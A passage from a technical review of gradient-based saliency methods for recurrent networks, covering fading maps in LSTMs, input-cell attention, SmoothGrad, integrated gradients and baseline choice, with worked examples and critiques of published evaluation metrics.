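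An average also allows a statistical test. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies* includes a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The study computes a map for every target month associated with an El Niño event between 1980 and 2021, then tests at each point of the ocean whether the mean derivative with respect to surface temperature differs from zero. A significant result means the effect has a reasonably consistent direction across events. A mean near zero is harder to interpret, because the location may have no influence or may raise the prediction in some years and lower it in others.

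The negation example shows how such cancellation arises. If half the sentences in a collection contain "good" and the other half "not good", the derivatives for "good" are 1 and −1, and their mean is zero. The average map would suggest that the word has no effect on the network's output. Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation but lets a few runs dominate. If 999 runs of the latch have a derivative of a billionth and one run at the basin boundary has a derivative of 2,200, the mean is 2.2, which is far from the derivative of any run. The median would be a billionth and would give no sign of the run at the boundary.

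Basin boundaries also make averages hard to estimate. Let $x_1$ vary evenly between −2 and 2 in the latch, with all other inputs zero. The state $h_{20}$ rises by 1.72 over this range, so the true mean derivative is 0.43. But about 95% of the rise occurs between −0.001 and 0.001, a two-thousandth of the range. A random sample of 100 values has a 95% chance of missing this strip, which usually makes the estimated mean far too low. If one value falls in the middle of the strip, the estimate jumps to about 22. Metz and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chaotic systems, where random variation smooths the average loss, but the variance of the individual gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The number of samples needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially too. Integrated gradients, covered in a later section, also averages derivatives, but along a path from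 a baseline to one particular input.

Text also requires a choice of which derivatives to average together. A point in the Pacific is the same place in every El Niño event, but the third words of two reviews are usually unrelated. Averaging by position shows how sensitivity depends on distance from the end of the text, while averaging by word shows how strongly the network tends to respond to a word such as "good". However, averaging by word combines "good", "not good" and "good for nothing", so it removes the context that a recurrent network is designed to use.

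## Whether a faded map means an unused input

Maps of long sequences are often dark at the early time steps. Sometimes this is because the network never learned to use those inputs. But a network can also depend on inputs that look dark in its map, for two reasons.

One reason a map can fade at an input the network still uses is that the network stores the input robustly. In the latch from the previous section, for example, removing the first input changes the final state far more than the derivative with respect to that input predicts.

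The other reason is scale. Suppose a linear memory, $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, reads a 1 followed by 44 zeros, and the sign of the final state decides the class. The final state is 0.0097, so the class is positive, entirely because of the first input. The derivative for that input is also 0.0097, compared with 1 for the last input, so the first input looks black in a heatmap. The linear prediction is exact here, unlike in the latch.

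Running the network with very different early inputs helps distinguish these cases. If the output does not change for any sequence, the network does not use the early inputs. If the output changes about as much as the derivative predicts, a logarithmic colour scale would have shown their influence. If it changes far more, the network probably stores the inputs robustly.

### Boxes hidden in noise

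In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested LSTM maps on artificial data, so they knew where the information was. Each example had 100 features over 100 time steps, filled with random noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They added 1 to every value inside a box of cells for positive examples and subtracted 1 for negative examples. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30.

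They trained several networks to tell the two classes apart and scored how well each map overlapped with the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy first and overlap second:

| Position of the box | LSTM | LSTM with max pooling | LSTM with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4%, 0.000 | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.124 |
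| Late | 100%, 0.019 | 100%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.110 |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's map cannot reliably detect important inputs at arbitrary times. The accuracies support only part of this conclusion. With the early box, the LSTM's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing from that box, and a map that leaves the box dark is correct. With the late box, the early inputs contained no information to detect.

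Only the middle box shows a network using inputs that are dark on its map. The box ended around step 70, and only noise followed. The LSTM could reach 98.6% only by using the box, yet its map was bright only in the last few steps. The result does not show whether the box was dark on the map because of robust storage or because of scale.

Other versions of the test add little on this point. When the box moved between examples, or when three smaller boxes replaced it in the early or middle part, the LSTM's accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. Surprisingly, a bidirectional LSTM also failed on the early and middle boxes, at 50.7% and 53.2%, even though its backward half processes the early box last. It may have failed because the classifier used only the outputs at the final time step, where the backward half has processed a single input.

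### What the overlap score measures

The overlap score, called weighted Jaccard similarity, is

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of a cell in the input, $R_i$ is the size of the derivative for that cell, and the sums run over all 10,000 cells. The score therefore compares raw derivatives with the sizes of the inputs, two quantities with no common scale.

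Suppose the box covers 30% of the cells and a map is 1 everywhere inside it and 0 everywhere outside. This flawless map scores only about 0.23, because the denominator includes the noise outside the box. If every derivative in the box is 0.01 instead of 1, the heatmap looks the same after the usual scaling, but the score falls to about 0.003. A score near zero can therefore result from a wrong pattern or only from small values.

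The results with max pooling support the same conclusion. Max pooling takes the largest value that each hidden unit reaches at any time step and passes those values to the output layer. The gradient therefore goes directly to the steps where the maxima occurred, without travelling back from the last step. This network classified the early box almost perfectly, yet the overlap was only 0.002. The overlap was just as low for the late box, so distance in time cannot explain the low values. The derivatives may have been small everywhere, or large in only a few cells.

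The second measure has a similar weakness. Ismail and colleagues call it a Euclidean distance, but their formula sums the absolute differences between the map and a reference that is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, then divides by the number of cells in the box. Lower scores are better, and a completely black map scores 1. The LSTM scored 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985 for the three positions, so by this measure its maps were about as good as a black one. The modified network scored between 0.89 and 0.91, only slightly better. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) objected that the reference value of 1 is arbitrary. Increasing a derivative inside the box beyond 1 worsens the score, although a larger derivative indicates a more important input.

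The bias towards recent steps is probably real, since the heatmaps show it directly and the LSTM's overlap rose when the box was at late steps. But the scores are a poor measure of how large the bias is, and they cannot be compared between networks whose derivatives differ in scale.

### Inputs that the network has not learned to use

The failure on the early box comes from training. The network receives one label per example, and the error signal has to travel back at least 70 steps to reach the box. If the signal vanishes before then, training cannot adjust how the network stores those inputs.

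However, vanishing gradients do not always prevent learning. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) compares tasks that differ in how much they depend on distant error signals. In one, the network applies a fixed table of rules to a sequence and receives the correct answer at every step. Almost none of the error signal from the end of the sequence reached a hidden state about 895 positions earlier. The network could still learn, because each use of a rule had an error signal nearby and the network uses the same weights at every step.

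In another task, each sequence begins with new pairs of keys and values, and the network must later recall the value for a given key. Jiang trained one version without the part of the weight gradient that crosses boundaries placed every 128 positions. It reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. A failure to store a pair produces an error only when the network is later asked for the value, so nearby error signals can't replace the missing part of the gradient. The early box is similar, since a failure to store it produces an error only at the final label.

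Whether a network learns such a task depends heavily on its initial gate settings. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, trained 720 LSTMs and GRUs with 64 hidden units each on two tasks: the adding problem, with sequences of 100 to 400 steps, and recalling a symbol shown at the first step of a sequence of 30 to 250 steps.

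Half the networks started with conventional gate settings. The other half used chrono initialisation, which sets the gate offsets so that some hidden units start with short memories and others with memories about as long as the sequence. Within 5,000 training updates, all 360 chrono networks learned their task, but only 120 of the 360 conventional ones did.

Many of the failed runs were learning slowly and succeeded with more training. Kholodniak and Prokhorov trained 160 of the conventional runs for up to 20,000 updates. Of these, 25 had succeeded within the first 5,000 updates and 121 had succeeded by the end. A map may therefore be dark at an early input because training stopped too soon, even though the architecture could have learned to use that input.

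### Whether an early map predicts later learning

Kholodniak and Prokhorov also measured how quickly sensitivity fades with distance. They projected the final hidden state onto four random directions, differentiated each projection with respect to every input, and averaged the logarithms of the derivatives' sizes at each distance from the end. They then fitted a straight line to these averages over the more recent half of the sequence and used its slope to summarise the decay. The slope describes the hidden state in general, not a particular target score.

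Before training and without any regularisation, the average slopes were:

| Network | Slope per step | Approximate loss of sensitivity per step |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional GRU | −0.514 | 40% |
| Conventional LSTM | −0.185 | 17% |
| Chrono GRU | −0.044 | 4% |
| Chrono LSTM | −0.042 | 4% |

After 100 training updates on the recall task with 45 steps, the conventional GRU was about ten orders of magnitude less sensitive to the first input than to the last. The gap was about three orders of magnitude for the conventional LSTM, while the sensitivity of the chrono networks varied little across the steps.

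The comparison between architectures suggests that a network whose map fades early in training can still learn. On the adding problem with 200 and 400 steps, the conventional GRU had a slope of about −0.26 after 100 updates, which leaves about five trillionths of the sensitivity over 100 steps, yet it went on to learn. The conventional LSTM had a slope of only −0.13, which leaves about two millionths, but it did not learn within 5,000 updates.

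The slope also added little to the predictive value of the early validation error. Kholodniak and Prokhorov used each run's settings and early validation error to predict whether it would succeed, with separate estimates for each combination of task, architecture and initialisation. Adding the slope lowered the prediction error (log loss) only from 0.162 to 0.154, an improvement that could be due to chance.

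They then compared networks that had the same settings but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the training data. For pairs in which one network learned and the other did not, they measured how often the successful one had the flatter slope. This proportion, called the concordance, was 0.735 in the original runs, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Because they had noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, they planned a test with 195 new runs, in which the concordance was 0.613.

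Even that link is uncertain. The 95% interval was 0.515 to 0.698 when accounting only for the choice of settings, but 0.409 to 0.779 when also accounting for the seeds that different settings shared. The result also varied between tasks. The concordance was above 0.6 in all seven groups of LSTMs on recall, but between 0.19 and 0.55 in the four groups that learned the adding problem.

A bright early region does not prove that the network uses those inputs, either. After 100 updates on the adding problem, the average derivative of the chrono LSTM's output was about 0.005 with respect to both the marked and the unmarked numbers. In a network that has solved the task, it should be 1 for marked numbers and 0 for unmarked ones. The early inputs could affect the output, but the network had not yet learned which of them mattered.

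### Brain scans with a rest period at the end

Ismail and colleagues also tested their LSTMs on real brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. The networks had to determine whether the person being scanned was gambling or doing a memory task. Each scan had 48 time steps, with readings from 360 brain regions at each step. The person performed the task during the first 38 steps and rested during the last 10. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than guessing, so those steps contained no usable information about the task.

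More than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from the rest period, which makes up only 21% of the series. The map may still give the correct derivatives. A disturbance during the rest period enters the hidden state shortly before the end of the series, so it can change the output even if ordinary rest readings do not contribute to the network's decision.

Deleting inputs gave a more direct test of what the networks used:

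| Network tested | Deleted tenth chosen by the map of | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | the LSTM itself | 2 points |
| LSTM | the modified network | 6 points |
| Modified network | the modified network itself | 9.5 points |

The first two rows matter most because they concern the same network. The LSTM lost three times as much accuracy when the deleted inputs were chosen from the other network's map instead of its own, so it must have depended on inputs that its own map ranked below readings from the rest period. The third row is harder to compare with the others because one network may tolerate gaps in its input better than another.

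### Attention as a way around the recurrence

The modified network in these tests uses input-cell attention. At each time step, the LSTM receives a weighted average of all the inputs so far in place of the current input alone. With a single set of weights, the average is

$$m_t = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} w(x_s)\,x_s}{\sum_{s \le t} w(x_s)}, \qquad w(x) = \exp\big(v^\top \tanh(V x)\big)$$

where training sets the vector $v$ and the matrix $V$. The full method computes several such averages with different weights. In their experiments, Ismail and colleagues combined them into one by taking their mean.

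The average at the last step includes every input, so the gradient can reach any of them in one step. If all 100 inputs have equal weight, each contributes one hundredth of $m_{100}$, however early it arrived. In another test, the networks received images of the handwritten digits 1, 6 and 7 one row at a time. The LSTM's maps faded towards the early rows, while the modified network's maps also highlighted strokes in those rows.

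One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that this leaves the LSTM unchanged, so gradients through its recurrence still vanish and the better map comes from the attention in front of it. Ismail and colleagues replied with a network that used attention only in the last ten steps. Its map faded more slowly than the plain LSTM's but still faded, so they argued that attention has to act at every step. The reviewer was not convinced and suggested that the sudden change in input might have disrupted the LSTM.

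The formula supports the reviewer's main point. The weight $w(x_s)$ depends only on the input itself, so shuffling the inputs does not change the average at the last step. That average is also enough to solve the box task without a recurrent network. With equal weights, an early box shifts the average of each feature it covers up or down by 0.3, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Another reviewer had asked what would happen if the network used attention without an LSTM, and on the box task it would probably have done just as well.

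The map is therefore even over time because of the way the network averages its inputs, just as an ordinary LSTM's map fades because of its recurrence. This evenness does not show that the recurrence has learned to retain information from early inputs.

### Training a network to match its map

The other remedy keeps the architecture and changes the training. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) proposes that training should repeatedly compute the input gradients, mask the inputs with the smallest ones, and run the network on the masked version $\tilde{x}$ as well as on the original. The loss then has two terms:

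$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term measures how far the output $f(x)$ is from the correct answer $y$. The second measures how much the output changes when the inputs with small gradients are removed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

A latch would incur a large penalty, because masking its dark first input changes the result completely. Training can reduce the penalty by making the output more sensitive to that input or less dependent on it. Either change makes a dark region a better sign that the network does not use the inputs there.

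The method's stated aim is to reduce noise in the gradients while keeping the network's predictive performance, which is different from stopping them from fading with distance. The penalty does less for inputs that look dark in the map because their gradients are small. If masking sets the first input of the linear memory to zero, the final state changes by only 0.0097, so the penalty is small and the input can stay dark in the map even though it decided the class.

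### Whether the new map explains the old network

Both remedies produce a new network, and a map describes only the network it came from. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by different means, especially when the data repeat information. In the box data, one network might rely on the first ten steps of the box and another on the last ten.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) cites work from 2023 in which networks trained by the same method had markedly different gradient maps when they started from different random weights or were trained on different samples of the same kind of data. The maps also depend on the training method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that image classifiers have noisy, diffuse maps after ordinary training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, gives sharper maps that are sometimes unstable.

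*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) introduces the explanation gap, a measure of how much the explanation of a network altered to give a more readable map differs from that of the original network it replaces. These three works study image classifiers, so such differences may not be the same size in recurrent networks.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the map. A neuroscientist who wants to know which brain regions distinguish two tasks can use any network that classifies the scans well, and can check whether several such networks agree. A doctor who asks why a patient monitor raised an alarm needs an explanation of the network that raised it. A retrained network's map can at most suggest inputs for the doctor to examine. The doctor can then test these as in the deletion test on the brain scans, by removing them and running the original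 network again to see whether its output changes.

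## Multiplying by the input and averaging gradients along a path

Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients leave the network unchanged and combine its ordinary gradients differently. Gradient times input can correct a map that is dark because of scale, and integrated gradients can correct one that is dark because the network stores information robustly. SmoothGrad instead addresses irregular variation between the maps of nearly identical inputs.

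### Gradient times input

The score of an input is its derivative multiplied by its value, summed over the entries of the vector:

$$R_t = \sum_d \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,x_{t,d}$$

For a word vector, $R_t$ is the linear prediction of how much the target score would fall if the vector shrank to zero. Unlike the sign for a single entry, the sign of $R_t$ therefore indicates whether the word supports the target score (positive) or counts against it (negative).

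For the linear score $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the method gives 6 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while the plain map ranked $x_2$ first. Likewise, for the linear memory that reads a 1 followed by 44 zeros, the first input is now the brightest cell. It scores 0.0097, and every other input scores exactly zero.

Multiplying the derivative by the input removes the dependence on units, but only if the units share the same zero. Changing grams to kilograms makes the derivative a thousand times larger and the value a thousand times smaller, so the product stays the same. Changing Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero, so the product changes. If the derivative is 0.1 per degree Celsius, a temperature of 37 °C scores 3.7, but the same temperature expressed as 98.6 °F scores 5.5.

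When the gradient is multiplied by the input, an input of zero always scores zero, however strongly the network responds to it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Medical time series often have the same problem, because standardising the readings turns an average blood pressure into 0. A normal reading may prevent an alarm, but it still scores zero.

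The scores sum to the output only for certain functions. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by any positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$, so that $S(\alpha x) = \alpha S(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S(x)$$

A state space layer with fixed coefficients, no offset and an initial state of zero satisfies this condition. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth show in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that many ordinary deep networks also satisfy it once their bias terms are removed. A tanh network does not, because doubling its inputs less than doubles its output. Products also fail the condition. For $S = x_1x_2$, doubling both inputs quadruples the output, and the scores sum to twice the output. An LSTM contains both products and squashing functions such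 as tanh.

Gradient times input can fail badly on the latch. With inputs 2, 0 and 0, the final state of 0.872 is entirely due to $x_1$, but the method gives $x_1$ a score of only 0.015.

### SmoothGrad on a recurrent trajectory

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the derivatives of an image classifier can change sharply between two images that look identical. They proposed averaging the map over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

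$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\big(x + \epsilon_j\big), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In their tests, noise of 10 to 20% of the input's range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye on a sample of 200 images, which is evidence that the maps look more coherent but doesn't establish that they are more faithful.

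A recurrent network receives new noise at every time step, and the noise accumulates in its hidden state. In a linear memory that keeps 90% of its content per step, the standard deviation of the noise in the state settles at 2.3 times that of the noise in each input, and at 99% it settles at 7.1 times. In a memory that keeps everything, it reaches ten times the input level after 100 steps. A moderate setting of $\sigma$ can therefore move the later states far from the original trajectory, and in a chaotic network the noisy copies separate exponentially. The displacement doesn't matter for a purely linear memory, since the derivative is the same everywhere, but in a nonlinear network it means that gradients are computed at states the original run never visited.

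Averaging over noisy copies does not solve the latch's problem either. Suppose $x_1 = 2$ is followed by 19 zeros, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is added to $x_1$ alone. The basin boundary is five standard deviations away, so practically every copy stays on the flat part of the curve and the average gradient stays close to zero.

At the boundary, smoothing helps in principle. With all inputs at zero and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on $x_1$, the slope of the averaged $h_{20}$ is only 3.4, compared with about 2,200 without noise. Metz and colleagues note more generally that a bounded output has a bounded slope after smoothing. However, averaging backpropagated gradients over noisy copies estimates this slope poorly, because few copies fall in the narrow, steep region around zero and those that do have very large gradients.

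*PIPPS* (2019), which trains controllers in simulation, reports that the variance of the noise-averaged gradient was about 400,000 times larger after a change in the controller's parameters. An accurate average would have needed some 400 million runs. Metz and colleagues also consider estimating the slope from the outputs of noisy runs, without backpropagation. In their ripple example, the variance of this estimate stayed constant as the ripples became denser, while the variance of the backpropagated estimate kept growing.

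Adding noise can also produce impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that samples outside the valid range add noise to SmoothGrad's image maps. In a patient's record, the equivalent would be a negative heart rate or a body temperature that rises and falls sharply every minute.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

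$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The index $i$ runs over every entry of every time step, so the whole sequence moves at once. Completeness follows from looking at the output along this line. Let $G(\alpha) = S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$. By the chain rule,

$$G'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)$$

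Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $G(1) - G(0)$. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

The derivation requires the output to change continuously along the path. If a rollout selects a different word at some point along the path, the output jumps, and no derivative accounts for that jump.

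Only the latch's first input, $x_1$, differs from a baseline of zeros, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ get zero attribution and $x_1$ gets the whole 0.872. The gradient is tiny at the end of the path but large earlier on, at small values of $x_1$, where the state has not settled.

In the three-step example from earlier, where no unit is saturated, the two methods differ much less:

| Input | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
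|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.5$ | 0.089 | 0.112 |
| $x_2 = -0.2$ | −0.091 | −0.097 |
| $x_3 = 0.3$ | 0.272 | 0.290 |
| Sum (output: 0.305) | 0.270 | 0.305 |

Gradient times input is the same as integrated gradients with a zero baseline if the gradient is taken only at the end of the path, at the actual input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that researchers studying the inner workings of language models rediscovered gradient times input under the name attribution patching.

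Many other paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Two inputs are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the output. This argument is weaker for a recurrent network, because its output usually depends on the order of its inputs.

### The baseline decides the question

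For the latch, three baselines give $x_1$ three different attributions:

| Baseline for $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.872 |
| −2 | 1.744 |
| 1 | 0.032 |

All three are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline: no signal, the opposite signal, or a weaker signal of the same kind. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes explicit baselines as an advantage because they make the question clear. It also warns that the average state of a system, a common baseline, may never occur.

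Like gradient times input, the method assigns zero attribution to an input that equals its baseline, so a normal blood pressure encoded as zero still scores zero with a zero baseline. The attribution no longer depends on the unit, provided the baseline represents the same physical temperature or pressure in both units.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero. For text they use zero vectors, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. In a recurrent network, however, a hundred zero vectors still cause a hundred updates, and the gates' biases can move the state a long way, so the score at the baseline needs checking.

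A learned token for missing text would be a safer baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token of a model trained to fill in masked words, so the baseline appeared constantly in training. Models that predict the next word from the previous ones, as most recurrent language models do, have no such token, and zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to them.

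Another option is to try several baselines and check whether the conclusion holds. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for brain recordings, using one baseline of zeros and one of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data.

### Steps along the path

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, the points start one step from the baseline and end at the input. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to keep the error within 5% in most networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. For a hundred-word text, even 50 steps take about as much computation as occluding each word in turn.

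For the three-step latch, the sum gives 0.648 with 10 steps and 0.850 with 100. Most of the shortfall comes from the steep stretch next to the baseline. Including the baseline and giving both endpoints half weight yields 0.872 with only 10 steps.

That improvement fails when the baseline lies on a basin boundary and the sequence is long. For the latch with $x_1 = 2$ followed by 19 zeros, the correct attribution is 0.859, and about 95% of it arises in the first 0.05% of the path. With 300 steps, the published sum gives about 0.002. Adding the baseline at half weight gives 7.4, because the derivative there is 2,200. The published sum would need about 50,000 steps to come within 5% of the correct value.

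Completeness provides a partial check on the error, because the attributions should add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, which takes two forward runs to compute. The check can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel in the sum.

Plotting the output along the path requires only forward runs and shows where to place the steps. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the region where the output changes quickly, on the grounds that gradients from the flat regions are less informative. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found in tests on image classifiers that gradients from the flat part of the path often dominated the result and pointed in quite different directions from those in the steep part.

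*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports the opposite imbalance for large language models. Points near the zero baseline resembled no real text but had large gradients, which dominated the integral, and the paper concludes that the method performs poorly for such models. Large gradients near the baseline can be appropriate, as they are in the latch, because the sign of its state is decided there. But the network's behaviour on inputs it was never trained on may determine how the credit is divided.

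### Changing one word at a time

On the straight line, all the words of a sentence fade in together, and a half-faded sentence may mean something else or nothing. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that its points lie close to real words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, keeps the line straight but moves one word at a time. To score word $t$, every other word keeps its true vector while word $t$ moves from the mask token $m$ to its own vector:

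$$\mathrm{SIG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - m_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(x_1,\dots,\,m+\alpha(x_t-m),\,\dots,x_T\big)\,d\alpha$$

The word's score is the sum over $d$, divided by a norm that is the same for the whole sentence.

Enguehard tested sequential integrated gradients on three transformers and three sets of film reviews, by masking the 20% of words that each method ranked highest or lowest and measuring how much the prediction changed. The sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients in 23 of 27 comparisons. For BERT on the Stanford sentences, masking the top 20% of words lowered the prediction by 0.392 with the sequential method and by 0.345 with the ordinary one. The tests did not include recurrent networks.

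The formula's word scores can be calculated with much less computation. By completeness, the sum over $d$ equals the output on the full sentence minus the output with word $t$ masked, which is what occlusion measures when it replaces a word with the mask token. For a sentence of 25 words, 26 forward passes produce the same ranking as 1,250 forward and backward passes at 50 steps per word. A one-directional recurrent network needs even less computation, because masking word $t$ leaves all earlier states unchanged. The integral only adds a breakdown of each word's score across the entries of its vector, which a word-level heatmap discards. Enguehard did not include occlusion among the competing methods, so the tests are better evidence for masking single words than for integrating gradients.

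The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the path. Sanyal and Ren had found that their bent path worked better than the straight one, but with the mask token as the baseline, the straight path did better than the bent one in 26 of Enguehard's 27 comparisons.

### TIMING: keeping parts of the series intact

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) raises a related objection for time series. With a zero baseline, every point on the path is the original series multiplied by $\alpha$. If a fever follows a fall in blood pressure, the two are always scaled together, so the method never computes gradients for a series in which one occurs without the other. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the scaled series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

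Their method keeps some segments of the series at their original values and scales the rest. If $M$ is 1 for the values that change and 0 for the others, the points on the path are

$$\alpha\,(M\odot x) + (1-M)\odot x$$

A value's attribution is averaged over random choices of $M$ in which that value changes. Drawing one new $M$ for each step, instead of repeating the whole integration many times, keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues state that the resulting attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

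The earlier score $S = g(1-2n)$ for "not good", which equals −1, shows how the methods divide an interaction. The last row keeps each word intact half the time, a simpler form of TIMING without segments:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, straight line | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, "not" enters first | 0 | −1 | −1 |
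| Integrated gradients, "good" enters first | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| One word at a time, before normalising | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Random words kept intact | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Three of these satisfy completeness, yet they differ on whether "good" counts for the score, against it or not at all. This is possible because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the path.

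Jang and colleagues tested TIMING mainly on a one-layer GRU. They introduced a measure called cumulative prediction difference, which deletes values one at a time, starting with the largest attribution in absolute terms, and adds up the sizes of all the changes in the prediction. Deleting the values all at once would let opposing effects cancel. Higher is better, and these are the results when zeros replaced the top 10% of values:

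| Data | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (deaths in intensive care) | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The gains on Boiler and Wafer are large, and the others are modest. On the hospital data, replacing values with their average instead of zero reduced the advantage, leaving scores of 0.250 and 0.243, each with a standard error of 0.015. Keeping whole segments also contributed little on this data. With the first 50 deletions, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342, random single points 0.350 to 0.354, and segments 0.366.

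Rankings that make the prediction swing up and down score better on this measure. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a signed method could inflate its result by alternating positive and negative values. An older test masks the top fifth at once and measures the percentage of predictions that stay the same, with lower being better. On that test, TIMING scored 97.5%, integrated gradients 97.4% and a competing method 92.1%. On synthetic data with known relevant points, TIMING had a recall of 0.434, against 0.851 for the same competing method, although the network may not have used exactly the points that generated the label.

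### Work from 2026

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the straight line. This is equivalent to a single integral that gives little weight to gradients near the original baseline. The attributions then sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, instead of minus the output at the original baseline. For a latch, this removes the part that matters. With baselines drawn evenly, $x_1$ in the three-step latch receives about 0.13 instead of 0.872.

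*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also reweights the gradients along the path. It describes its method as most similar to the earlier IDGI, which weights by the squared gradient, so stretches where the model's output changes steeply count for more. None of these three methods is specific to sequences.

Work on time series has increasingly focused on the baseline. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that when a method scores whole windows of a signal, the explanation is often dominated by the fixed substitute, such as a flat line or noise. They divide a heart recording into medically meaningful intervals, such as the main spike of a beat, and use a generative model to produce a realistic replacement for each.

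*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines an absent observation as one that follows the usual seasonal pattern at the current level. The paper builds this definition into a new forecasting network that selects its own evidence, so its explanations do not apply to an existing LSTM. But the definition could supply a baseline for integrated gradients. For an LSTM that forecasts electricity demand, the path would run from a typical day's curve to the observed one, and the attributions would divide the resulting change in the forecast among that day's departures from the typical curve.

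## Relevance propagation, decomposition and occlusion

Integrated gradients handles the latch by averaging many ordinary derivatives. Other methods don't use the ordinary derivative. Relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass, contextual decomposition splits up the forward pass, and occlusion runs the network again with part of the input replaced.

### Passing back the score itself

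Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 for image classifiers. The backward pass starts by setting the output unit's relevance to the target score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, and the shares must add up to the original amount, a requirement called conservation. Conservation resembles completeness, but the scores sum to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline.

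In a linear layer, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the usual epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to each term of the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

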